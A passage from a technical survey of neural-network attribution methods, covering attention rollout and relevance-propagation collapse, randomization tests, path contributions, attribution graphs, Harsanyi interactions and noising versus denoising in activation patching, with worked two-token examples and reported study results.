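Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with GradientExplainer, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients. The two methods' six highest-ranked variables overlapped by 50% to 78% on average, depending on depth, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Yet over all 72 variables, the rank correlation was close to zero at every depth. Rollout's rankings correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.80 between training runs, so random variation seems unlikely to explain the near-zero correlation between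 methods. The overlap among the top six is encouraging, but the cutoff is arbitrary and the study did not test whether removing those variables changed the predictions.

### Slower collapse in image models

The calculation for identical attention rows fits the age models much better than it fits DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* reports coefficients, averaged over 512 images, of 0.093 and 0.075 for two 12-layer versions and 0.0022 for a 24-layer version. Identical attention rows would give 0.00024 for 12 layers and 0.00000006 for 24. Attention in DINOv2 evidently preserves many more of the differences between tokens, but with a coefficient of 0.0022, the explanations for different patches still differ little.

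Measuring the coefficient of the full product is better than estimating it from the separate layers. Biccari and colleagues derive an upper bound by multiplying (1 + κ(A))/2 over all layers, where A is a layer's attention matrix. For image patches in DINOv2, each factor is exact in almost every case. Even so, the average bounds for the three models are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065, which are five to thirty times too large. Part of the excess comes from averaging over images. The rest arises because multiplying the coefficients of separate layers usually gives a much larger number than the coefficient of the full product.

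The coefficient also depends only on the two most different rows, so a single unusual token can determine it. Some versions of DINOv2 add register tokens, which do not correspond to any part of the image. In some layers, ignoring one of these tokens lowers the coefficient of the average attention matrix by as much as 0.16.

Models that read from left to right need a different interpretation because their first token can attend only to itself. Its row is therefore (1, 0, 0, …) at every depth, and the coefficient depends mainly on how much the other tokens attend to the first few positions. If the rows converge, they must converge to the first token's row, which appears in rollout as a tilt toward the start of the text.

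### Collapse of the network's own states

A network's states can remain distinct even when its rollout matrix collapses. Researchers use patch states from the 24-layer DINOv2 model to outline objects and estimate depth, which would be impossible if the patches had become interchangeable. The parts of the network that rollout omits may keep the states distinct, and DINOv2 also learns how strongly to scale each block's output.

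The two-token example shows how a value matrix can have this effect. The inputs, 2 and 1, differ by 1. Rollout's matrices would shrink that difference to 0.36, but the actual outputs, 0.52 and −0.65, differ by 1.17 because the value weight of −1 in layer 2 subtracts the attention average instead of adding it.

Proportional explanations can be correct. With attention frozen, the contributions to output token 1 are 1.04 and −0.52, and to output token 2 they are −1.30 and 0.65. The second pair is exactly −1.25 times the first because layer 2 uses only the difference between the middle tokens. Rollout gives the two outputs different profiles, although they should be proportional here.

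A network's states can also become alike. Dong and colleagues proved that in a network of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward blocks, the states of all tokens converge to the same vector at a doubly exponential rate. They measure how far the states are from the nearest matrix with identical rows. Apart from constants, their bound cubes this distance at each layer, so 0.1 becomes 0.001 and then 0.000000001. The convergence speeds up because similar states produce similar keys, which make the attention weights more uniform. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) extends the theorem to a related architecture and fills minor gaps in the original proof.

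Residual connections counteract this loss of rank. They also slow the collapse of rollout, but rollout consists only of averaging steps, so it cannot restore a difference that has shrunk.

### Non-negative relevance rules

The z-plus rule ignores negative contributions, so its layer maps have no negative entries. Each row also sums to 1, apart from the relevance that goes to biases, so the argument about weighted averages applies again. In relevance propagation, each row of the full product corresponds to a class, so when the product collapses, the heatmap hardly depends on the class being explained.

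Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that, excluding a few special cases, a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as the number of layers grows, provided the matrices converge. When the product is close to rank one, the last layers can change the heatmap's scale but not its pattern. This is a serious defect because the last layers determine the class.

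The two-token example shows why the sign matters. In layer 1, input 1 receives 0.857 of middle token 1's relevance and 0.182 of middle token 2's. Under the z-plus rule, input 1's share of the output must lie between these two values, regardless of the layers above. The basic rule assigns shares of 2.692 and −1.692 to the middle tokens, so input 1's share is 2.692 × 0.857 − 1.692 × 0.182 = 2, which is far outside that range.

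Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the collapse goes. They used 200 images for each network, including the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the true relevance at the output with two random vectors, propagated both down the network, and computed the cosine similarity of the resulting heatmaps. A similarity of 1 means the two heatmaps have the same pattern. Nearly all the methods they tested reached at least 0.99, including the z-plus rule and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The basic rule did not converge. On a network with only six layers, the median similarity for z-plus was above 0.999999.

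They also compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random class. Their measure of visual similarity was very close to 1 for the collapsing methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

Convolutional layers slow the collapse because each unit receives input from only a small part of the image. With kernels that cover a single position, relevance collapses separately at each position, so the upper layers can still affect how much relevance each region receives.

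### Randomization tests

Sixt and colleagues also used a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test replaces a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. A heatmap that stays the same while the network's output changes cannot be a faithful explanation of that output. The collapsing methods produced very similar heatmaps even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers.

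Several of LRP's developers responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), which criticizes these tests as a way to evaluate explanations. A method that produced pure noise would pass them, since its heatmaps would always change. Randomizing the upper layers leaves the activations in the lower layers unchanged, so a part of the image that strongly activates the lower layers may still have a large effect on the randomized network's output. A faithful heatmap should then still highlight that part.

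These objections do not answer the criticism of z-plus, however, because the experiments with random relevance vectors and random classes show the same collapse without changing the network's weights.

Binder and colleagues offer another explanation for LRP's results on randomization tests. They prove bounds on the size of alpha-beta scores that do not depend on the size of the network's weights, and they regard this as a form of robustness. Under the z-plus rule, for example, the scores at any layer add up to between 0 and 1 if the relevance at the output is 1. But the bound doesn't limit where the scores are located, so two heatmaps could satisfy it while highlighting completely different regions. Unlike rank-one collapse, the bound alone therefore cannot explain why the pattern stays the same.

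*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that these heatmaps represent the input information a network uses to make its decision, rather than a score for each input. If so, a heatmap could show a recognizable object and still be a poor attribution for a particular class.

Despite the collapse, z-plus did far better than the basic rule in removal tests on VGG-16, probably because the test images usually show one main object. A heatmap that highlights this object for every class can do well, because the test covers only one class. Sixt and colleagues point out that the problem is hard to see in common image datasets for this reason. Comparing the heatmaps for two classes in the same photograph would be a better check.

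### Signed rules

Negative entries are necessary but not sufficient to avoid this kind of collapse. The alpha-beta rule still collapsed with α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, the collapse was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Larger values can prevent the collapse, but they make the heatmaps noisy.

Sixt and colleagues also tested the common combination of the basic rule near the output and alpha-beta below it. On VGG-16, this made the heatmap respond to changes in the upper layers, but mostly whole regions became stronger or weaker while the fine detail stayed much the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not prevent the collapse.

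DeepLIFT did not collapse in the experiments. This method compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a blurred image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but lets each affect the other when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the method collapsed, as their theory predicted. This is good evidence that the exchange keeps the explanations distinct.

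### Measured residual weights

A more natural remedy for rollout is to measure how much each layer mixes tokens. If attention has weight λ in a layer and the residual connection has weight 1 − λ, a layer with identical attention rows multiplies the coefficient by exactly 1 − λ. Kobayashi and colleagues found that about 19% of the mixture in BERT-base comes from other tokens. As a rough illustration, setting λ to 0.19 in every layer gives a coefficient of 0.08 after 12 layers and 0.015 after 20, compared with 0.00024 and 0.00000095 for the standard weight of 0.5. A measured weight can delay the collapse considerably, but any constant weight above zero eventually produces it.

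Herasimchyk and colleagues analyse weights that change with depth in models that read from left to right. If the attention weights λ have a finite sum over infinitely many layers, every token keeps some of its own information. If the sum is infinite and at least a share ε of every token's attention goes to the first token, each layer multiplies the weight on all other positions by at most 1 − ελ, and that weight approaches zero. Their tests of measured weights in trained language models did not examine whether explanations for different tokens remained distinct.

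### Summing and skipping layers

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, changed how the layers are combined. Their method PLUS treats the states at each layer as if they were the inputs, explains the output from there with any attribution method, and adds up the resulting maps. For a network with L layers,

PLUS = the sum over l of the attribution from the states entering layer l to the output.

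SkipPLUS sums over only the second half of the layers. Several earlier methods are special cases of PLUS, including GradSAM, which adds GenAtt's layer maps instead of multiplying them.

Mehri and colleagues were mainly concerned with vanishing attributions, where multiplying many small entries gives values close to zero. On ViT-Base, ALTI's product of layer maps was nearly all zeros and did worse than random scores. Vanishing is a different problem from rank-one collapse, in which the rows of the product become identical. The rows of a rollout matrix can become identical without becoming small, because each row always sums to 1.

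Summing can reduce rank-one collapse in rollout. In a 20-layer network with identical attention rows, the ordinary rollout coefficient is 0.00000095. Dividing the sum by the number of maps gives a coefficient of 0.05 for PLUS and 0.10 for SkipPLUS. However, the remaining difference between rows comes entirely from the residual connection, which links each output to the input at the same position, because the attention matrices contain no distinctions for summing to recover.

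In the two-token example, SkipPLUS uses only layer 2. The table gives the scores for inputs 1 and 2, with PLUS again divided by the number of maps.

| Attribution method | From the input | PLUS | SkipPLUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| DecompX | 1.04, −0.52 | 1.22, −0.70 | 1.40, −0.88 |

DecompX gives the frozen network's exact contributions, so PLUS and SkipPLUS make the answer less accurate here. They treat middle token 1 as if it contained only input 1, although input 2 contributed 0.5 of its value of 3.5.

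The results on large image models were much better. Mehri and colleagues tested three vision transformers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 2,000 bone X-rays, removing patches from the input instead of painting over them. DecompX alone produced noisy maps when it started from the early layers. With SkipPLUS, it did better than every other method in every test except the insertion tests on EVA Large, one of the three models, where a gradient method combined with PLUS did slightly better.

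Some caution is appropriate because the researchers chose the middle layer after trying different starting points on similar tests. Random maps also had high insertion scores, since the models can often recognize an image from a random selection of patches. Still, the improvement suggests that patch positions in these models remain closely tied to their own parts of the image halfway through the network, and that the error from ignoring earlier mixing is smaller than the noise from tracing it.

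## Single paths and joint effects of inputs

The chain rule combines layer maps without any freezing. If J1, J2, …, JL are the derivative matrices of the layers, the derivative of the whole network is the product JL × … × J2 × J1. This product is exact, but only for very small changes to the input.

Derivatives can be misleading about which inputs matter. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) use a small test network with inputs a and b, a hidden unit c = a × b, and the output d = a + b − c. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The derivative of d with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, and the derivative with respect to b is also 0. Judging by the derivatives, neither input matters, but setting both to zero would change the output from 1 to 0.

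Frozen layer maps reproduce the output. Freezing b as the multiplier of a makes the unit c count as a contribution from a alone. Input a then contributes 1 directly and −1 through c, and input b contributes 1. Freezing a instead attributes the whole output to a. Both divisions add up to the output, but neither accounts for how the multiplier changes with its own input.

### Pullbacks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, propose using frozen maps wherever explanation methods now use gradients. They write the network as f(x) = W(x)x, where W(x) is the product of the frozen layer matrices for input x (biases need an extra column). To explain an output direction u, such as the score of one class, they compute the pullback

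ν(x) = W(x)ᵀu.

The dot product of ν(x) with x equals the score exactly, so the pullback plays the same role as the weights of a linear model. Unlike the gradient, the pullback does not account for how W(x) changes with x.

For ReLU and max-pooling, the exact pullback and the gradient are the same. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore soften the gates, in the backward calculation only, by replacing each one with an estimate of how often it would be open for similar inputs. Suppose a ReLU receives −0.3, and this value varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 across similar inputs. The ReLU is closed, but it would be open for about 31% of those inputs, so the softened gate is 0.31 instead of 0.

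Pullbacks were tested as a replacement for gradients on three image classifiers, using four explanation procedures, five measures of quality and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. On ResNet-50, the error in predicting how the output responds to changes in the image fell from 83 to 6 when a softened pullback replaced the plain gradient.

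This is good evidence for softening, but weaker evidence for the idea behind pullbacks. Two of the classifiers are convolutional networks in which the exact pullback is the gradient, so softening must account for the entire improvement. A softened map no longer reproduces the output. For example, with a gate of 0.31, the closed ReLU above would appear to output −0.09. The third classifier, a transformer called PVT, is a fairer test of freezing because its gates are already soft and keep their original values. On PVT, pullbacks did better in 13 of 20 comparisons and worse in five.

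Satkiewicz and colleagues also add the pullback to the image, recompute the pullback, and repeat this a few times. Ten such steps towards the class "ostrich" produce recognizable necks, eyes and beaks in photographs without ostriches, while gradients mostly produce noise. But the maps are less specific to the class than those from gradients. On ResNet-50, the average similarity between explanations for the true class and a random one was 0.21 with repeated pullbacks and 0.002 with repeated gradients. The researchers suggest this is because classes share visual features.

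### What a sum over paths hides

Frozen maps and derivatives both give each input a total over all its paths, so paths with opposite signs can cancel without this showing in the total. In the two-token example, input 1 reaches output token 1 through paths that contribute 1.20 and −0.16, for a score of 1.04. Input 2's paths contribute 0.20 and −0.72, for a score of −0.52. The scores alone don't show that one of input 1's paths lowers the output or that one of input 2's raises it.

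The amount of cancellation depends on how finely one divides the network. The path from input 1 through middle token 1 contributes 1.20, but at each layer it can go through attention or the residual connection. Separating these routes gives 2.00 through both residual connections, 1.00 through attention in layer 1 only, −1.20 through attention in layer 2 only, and −0.60 through attention in both. Separating the other paths in the same way brings the total to nine routes.

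| Division of the output | Positive total | Negative total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 1.04 | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| 4 paths | 1.40 | −0.88 | 0.52 |
| 9 routes | 3.50 | −2.98 | 0.52 |

Splitting an input's contribution into the contributions of single paths can never shrink the positive or negative total, but it can increase both by separating parts that had cancelled out. Greater cancellation among paths than among inputs is therefore partly a result of arithmetic.

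### Relevant walks

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2022) made individual paths the object of explanation in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. A graph neural network works on items joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule, and each layer updates an item from its neighbours. A walk is a sequence of items, one per layer, along which information can travel. Their method, GNN-LRP, follows relevance along a single walk instead of adding up all the walks that reach an input. As Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, write it, the relevance of a walk is

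the output relevance × the product of the propagation-matrix entries along the walk.

Scores for walks can show that an atom mattered because of its influence on a particular neighbour, which a single score per atom cannot show. Adding up the scores of the walks that stay within a group of atoms gives a score for the group.

Xiong and colleagues extend the idea to any set of units in any network. They scale the relevance of all paths to sum to 1 and treat it like a joint probability, except that it can be negative. For a network with layers 0 to L and one unit n from each layer,

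R(n0, …, nL) = R(n0 | n1) × R(n1 | n2) × … × R(nL).

Each factor R(n | m) is the share of unit m's relevance that goes to unit n below it, the same entry that appears in the layer maps of LRP. In the two-token example, dividing the four path contributions by the output of 0.52 gives:

| | Middle token 1 | Middle token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2.31 | −0.31 | 2.00 |
| Input 2 | 0.38 | −1.38 | −1.00 |
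| Total | 2.69 | −1.69 | 1.00 |

The usual rules of probability apply to this table. Each row sums to an input's relevance, and dividing an entry by its column total gives the share of a middle token's relevance that goes to that input. For input 1 and middle token 1, the share is 2.31 / 2.69 = 0.86. To find the relevance that passes through a chosen set of units without listing the paths, one runs LRP backwards and sets the relevance of all other units in those layers to zero.

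The framework assumes that the contributions to every unit have a positive sum. Even the two-token network breaks this assumption, because the contributions to output token 2 sum to −0.65. Negative contributions also limit the analogy with probability, because they can make the relevance of two units together larger than that of either one alone, which is impossible for a joint probability.

To test the method, Xiong and colleagues measured how much two units in different layers contribute together. They took the network's output, subtracted the outputs with each unit removed alone, and added back the output with both removed. In a linear network, the result equals the contribution of the paths through both units. The table gives each method's correlation with this measure or its extension to three layers. The first two columns are for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and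 the last two are for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG-16, channels | VGG-16, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of separate LRP scores | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing the whole set | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Joint relevance does best throughout, but none of the other methods was designed to measure what passes through two units together. The fall from 0.95 to 0.45 is more informative than this ranking, because it suggests that the approximation gets considerably worse when the path includes one more layer.

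In VGG-16, the researchers also looked for the pair of channels in two late layers with the highest joint relevance. (A channel is a group of units that detect the same feature at different positions.) Choosing the best channel in one layer and then its best partner can miss the strongest pair. For three photographs, the heatmaps for the selected pairs highlighted a bird's head, the fins of whales and the body of a fish, while ordinary LRP highlighted the animals more generally.

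A last experiment illustrates the need for normalization. A recurrent network processed 100 time steps, of which only step 80 determined the correct answer. Normalized relevance was highest at step 80, while unnormalized relevance exploded towards the start of the sequence. The contrast is somewhat artificial, because the unnormalized rule used α = 1.5 and β = 0, which can multiply the total by 1.5 at every step, or by about 100 trillion over 80 steps.

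### Complete Path Contribution

Relevance along a path depends on the chosen LRP rule. Liu and colleagues use derivatives instead, and avoid the restriction to small changes by adding up many small changes. They move the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. At each point they multiply the derivatives along a path, and they average the products over the line:

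contribution of a path = the average over the line of (the product of derivatives along the path) × (input value − baseline value).

The contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Adding up the paths from one input gives that input's integrated gradients attribution, and adding up the paths through one hidden unit gives an existing measure of that unit's importance. Lu and colleagues defined the same quantity for single paths in 2020 but did not use it to measure cancellation.

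In the network d = a + b − ab, the baseline is a = b = 0. The direct path from a has a derivative of 1 everywhere and contributes 1. The path from a through c, the product term, has a derivative of −b. This derivative goes from 0 to −1 along the line from the baseline to a = b = 1 and averages −0.5, so a gets 0.5 in total, as does b.

Liu and colleagues compare these contributions with path patching, which replaces the signal on one path with its baseline value. Patching the path from a through c raises the output by 1 if all other paths keep their original signals, but changes nothing if they are already at baseline. The path's own effect is therefore −1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Its contribution of −0.5 is the average of the two, which is also its Shapley value. Contributions equal Shapley values for functions built by adding and multiplying the inputs, as long as no input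 is multiplied by itself, but not for networks in general.

A network has too many paths to examine one by one. For a single input without averaging, the strongest path is easy to find, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and finding the largest sum is a standard problem. Averaging over a line makes this harder. Liu and colleagues build paths from the input upward and calculate an upper limit on how strong each unfinished path could become. At each step, they extend the path with the highest limit. Once a finished path's strength exceeds every remaining limit, it must be the strongest.

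In the two-token example, no path from input 1 can exceed 1.20 in size, and none from input 2 can exceed 0.72. The search extends paths from input 1, finds the one of size 1.20, and stops without extending any from input 2. The method took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the 100,000 strongest of about 10^28 paths in a 12-layer network. However, it has no guaranteed running time, and memory is a serious obstacle for larger models. Storing the derivatives between two layers of GPT-2 Small would take 2.5 terabytes.

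#### Cancelling paths in image classifiers

The main experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained to recognize handwritten digits. It examined a unit in the first hidden layer that was often active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". Many of the 16,384 paths from this unit to that score were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. A method that scores only whole units would have shown a contribution close to zero, just as it would if every path were weak.

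The cancellation persisted with black, grey, white and average-image baselines, although the unit's small net contribution changed. The researchers also patched all the positive paths at once, then all the negative ones. The output changed by about as much as the summed contributions predicted, which is good evidence that the cancelling paths have real effects.

They also measured cancellation for every unit in the layer by dividing the total size of the unit's positive and negative parts by its net contribution. This ratio was about three times as large for paths as for single connections, and networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly the same result. The table of routes shows that some increase was inevitable, but not necessarily one of this size.

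Fewer than 0.1% of all paths were enough to account for half the output, compared with about 1% of the connections between two layers and nearly 10% of the units in a layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that computation is sparser at the level of paths. But a list of units is still far shorter, because 10% of a layer is only 13 units, while 0.1% of the network's roughly 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million.

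In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, they grouped paths by whether each one passed through an attention head or the residual connection in each of two blocks. Paths through heads in both blocks contributed little in total, because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. The pattern also changed sign between images of the same class. When the two blocks were 1 and 10, nearly all of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both.

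The method has also been applied to a small convolutional model of the mouse retina, where 256 paths connect the two layers of channels. For one cell, three of these paths were enough to reproduce the pattern of light the cell responded to, with a correlation of 0.95. The model predicted that cell's recorded firing rate less well, with a correlation of 0.57.

### Attribution graphs

For large language models, it is more practical to make the network linear and reduce the number of units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do both in *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced attribution graphs. They train a substitute for the feed-forward blocks. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any one prompt and are often easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. For the prompt being explained, they freeze the attention weights and normalization factors, and add error terms that correct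 the substitute's mistakes so that the result matches the original model's output.

The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation times a fixed number. These effects are the edges of the graph. An edge can skip layers because of the residual connections, so paths between the same two features can have different lengths. To rank features by their total influence, the method takes the absolute values of the edges and scales those entering each feature to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence over paths of every length is

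B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Here A² adds up the paths with two edges, A³ those with three, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no loops.

The ranking discards the signs of the edges. In the two-token example, the same calculation would give input 1 an influence of 0.60 and input 2 an influence of 0.40, the same as multiplying norms. A feature with two strong paths that cancel would also rank highly. The ranking is useful for deciding what to keep in the graph, but it is not a breakdown of the output into contributions. As with other methods that freeze attention, the graph cannot show why the model attended to a token.

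### Joint effects and the Harsanyi interaction

A path connects one input to the output through several layers, while a joint effect involves several inputs at once. A network can have paths that cancel without having any joint effects. With attention frozen, the two-token example has four paths of mixed sign, but setting both inputs to zero changes the output by exactly the sum of the changes from setting each to zero separately.

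The Harsanyi interaction, which comes from game theory, is a standard definition of a joint effect. Let v(T) be the output when only the inputs in the set T are present and the others are masked, meaning that a neutral value replaces them. The interaction of a set S is

I(S) = the sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. For two inputs this becomes v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(nothing). It is the part of their combined effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects.

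For d = a + b − ab at a = b = 1, with zero as the masked value, the outputs are 0 with no inputs, 1 with either input alone and 1 with both. The interactions are therefore:

- I(a) = 1 − 0 = 1
- I(b) = 1 − 0 = 1
- I(ab) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

They add up to the output of 1. The −1 shows that the inputs are redundant, since the second adds nothing once the first is present. Methods that give one score per input have no place to put this number:

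| Method | Input a | Input b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen map, with b as the multiplier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Path contributions, added up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Removing one input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding one input to a blank input | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Better layer maps could not solve this. The function 0.5a + 0.5b also outputs 1 at this input and gives a and b scores of 0.5 each, yet a and b have no joint effect in it. The two scores alone therefore cannot distinguish the functions. The Shapley value always loses this information because it divides each interaction equally among its members. Here, a gets its own effect of 1 plus half of the interaction of −1.

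Keeping the paths separate helps in this network, where the two paths through c add up to exactly −1, but only because c just multiplies a by b. In a larger network, a hidden unit usually mixes separate and joint effects, and we cannot tell them apart from its paths.

### Following interactions through the layers

In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use these interactions to study how a network's computation develops with depth. The formula requires v to be a single number, but a layer's state is a long vector, so they train a separate linear classifier on each layer's states and use its confidence in the correct class as v. For every layer, they mask the input in all possible ways, record the classifier's output and compute the interactions. They compare each layer's interactions with the final layer's.

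The researchers studied three image classifiers on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and two versions of BERT on film reviews. The early and middle layers already contained most of the interactions found at the end, along with many extra ones. Later layers mainly removed these. Interactions among a few inputs were stronger than those among many, more likely to appear in other networks trained for the same task, and less variable when the researchers added noise to the input.

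This approach has no composition rule. It computes each layer's interactions directly from the original inputs, so it can show that an interaction disappeared between two layers but not which units removed it. Layer 4 may also never have used an interaction that a linear classifier can find in layer 3, so the interaction's disappearance doesn't necessarily mean that the network discarded something it relied on.

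#### Cost and masking

There are 2^n ways to mask n inputs, which is 1,024 for ten inputs, about a million for twenty, and about 10^59 for the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer. Cheng and colleagues therefore select a small number of words or patches. A matrix product can sum exponentially many paths with little computation, but no comparable method exists for subsets of inputs in an arbitrary network.

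The result also depends on the value that replaces a masked input. If masking set a and b to 0.5 instead of 0, their interaction in the example would shrink from −1 to −0.25. Cheng and colleagues use the average value for images and a mask token for text. They acknowledge that such choices can introduce bias and point to a method for learning better values.

#### Do networks really compute with these interactions?

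Cheng and colleagues argue that interactions are basic patterns of inference that the network has encoded. One of their reasons is that the interactions reproduce the output exactly for all 2^n masked inputs. This proves little by itself, because 2^n numbers can always match 2^n outputs, even those of a network with random weights.

Their stronger argument is that few interactions are large. They found an average of about 22 important interactions per MNIST image and 46 per CIFAR-10 image, and a handful of them could approximate the output for every masked input. Earlier work proves that interactions must be sparse if the network responds smoothly to masking. A random function would not usually have such a short description, so this sparsity is evidence of structure. The similarity between separately trained networks is further evidence of it.

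But the procedure favours sparsity. Besides the interactions defined above, which require all members to be present, Cheng and colleagues use OR interactions, which take effect if any member is present. They split the output between the two types to minimise the total size of the interactions. They also allow each masked output to be corrected by up to 4% of the output range, because a little noise can change the interactions considerably.

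The split also affects what the explanation means. When its inputs are 0 or 1, the network a + b − ab is the function "a or b". Its output can be described as one OR interaction of 1, or as two separate effects of 1 each and a joint effect of −1. Both descriptions match all four masked outputs. The shorter one is easier to understand, but matching the outputs is no evidence that the network computes the result that way. Interactions seem best regarded as a compact description of how the output responds to masking, and they may not correspond to steps inside the network.

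Different definitions can also lead to different conclusions. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measure how two inputs affect each other when m other inputs are present, averaged over all choices of those m inputs. Across many architectures, the effects were strong when m was small or large and weak in between. They attribute the weak effects to the larger number of possible contexts, which makes the training signal less consistent. With 12 inputs, a pair has one context when none or all of the other ten are present, but 252 when five are.

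The two studies measure different things, so this need not conflict with the finding that effects of many inputs are weak. Deng and colleagues' measure sums all Harsanyi interactions that contain the pair and fit within the context. A simple effect of two inputs therefore counts at every value of m, including the largest.

### Interaction terms in activation patching

Joint effects also occur between internal components, where they distort activation patching. Researchers often use patching as a standard against which to judge other methods, as Ferrando and Voita did for their information-flow routes. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two common ways of doing it measure different quantities. One can run the model on the original prompt and replace a component's value with the one from a contrasting prompt, which is called noising.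 Or one can run the contrasting prompt and restore the original value, which is called denoising. The two are related by

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The interaction is the Harsanyi formula for two participants, the component and everything that bypasses it. In a transformer, residual connections ensure that something always bypasses the component.

In the small network, let a be the component and b the bypass, with both at 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the contrasting one. Noising a leaves the output at 1, so a seems to have no effect. Denoising a raises the output from 0 to 1, so a seems to produce the whole output. The two results differ because of the interaction between a and b, which is −1. Some attention heads in GPT-2 Small behave much like this. On the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", they act as backups for the heads that supply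 the name. Noising gives the backups low scores because the main heads are still working.

Switching to denoising causes the opposite problem. If the output were a × b, denoising a alone would have no effect because b would still be 0. In the same task, denoising gives scores near zero to heads that detect repeated names, because their contribution depends on other heads being active.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of attention heads from the two procedures. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. For the name task, it was 0.92 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when the prompts differed more. In GPT-2 Medium, this last correlation was 0.15. A ranking based on patching can therefore depend heavily on the direction of patching and the choice of contrast.

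They also prove that the size of the interaction is at most the change in the component, times the change in the bypass, times the greatest curvature of the rest of the network between the two prompts. The interaction is zero if the rest of the network is linear plus a constant between those prompts. This bound explains why similar prompts give consistent rankings. It also means that some benchmarks are too easy. Researchers often test methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, and in 99 of 129 such programs the interaction was practically zero everywhere.

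Patching several components at once adds an interaction for each pair and larger group of them, so their separate scores may not predict the combined effect. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the values of all 144 attention heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 3.7 points. Replacing only the 26 heads believed to perform the task lowered it by roughly 4.7.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) finds similar terms when weight edits remove components. The total interaction divides into one term for each edited layer and a remainder for effects between layers. The paper gives an exact formula for the remainder for two layers, but not yet a usable limit on its size. In a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the interaction was measurably different from zero in three of five test cases.
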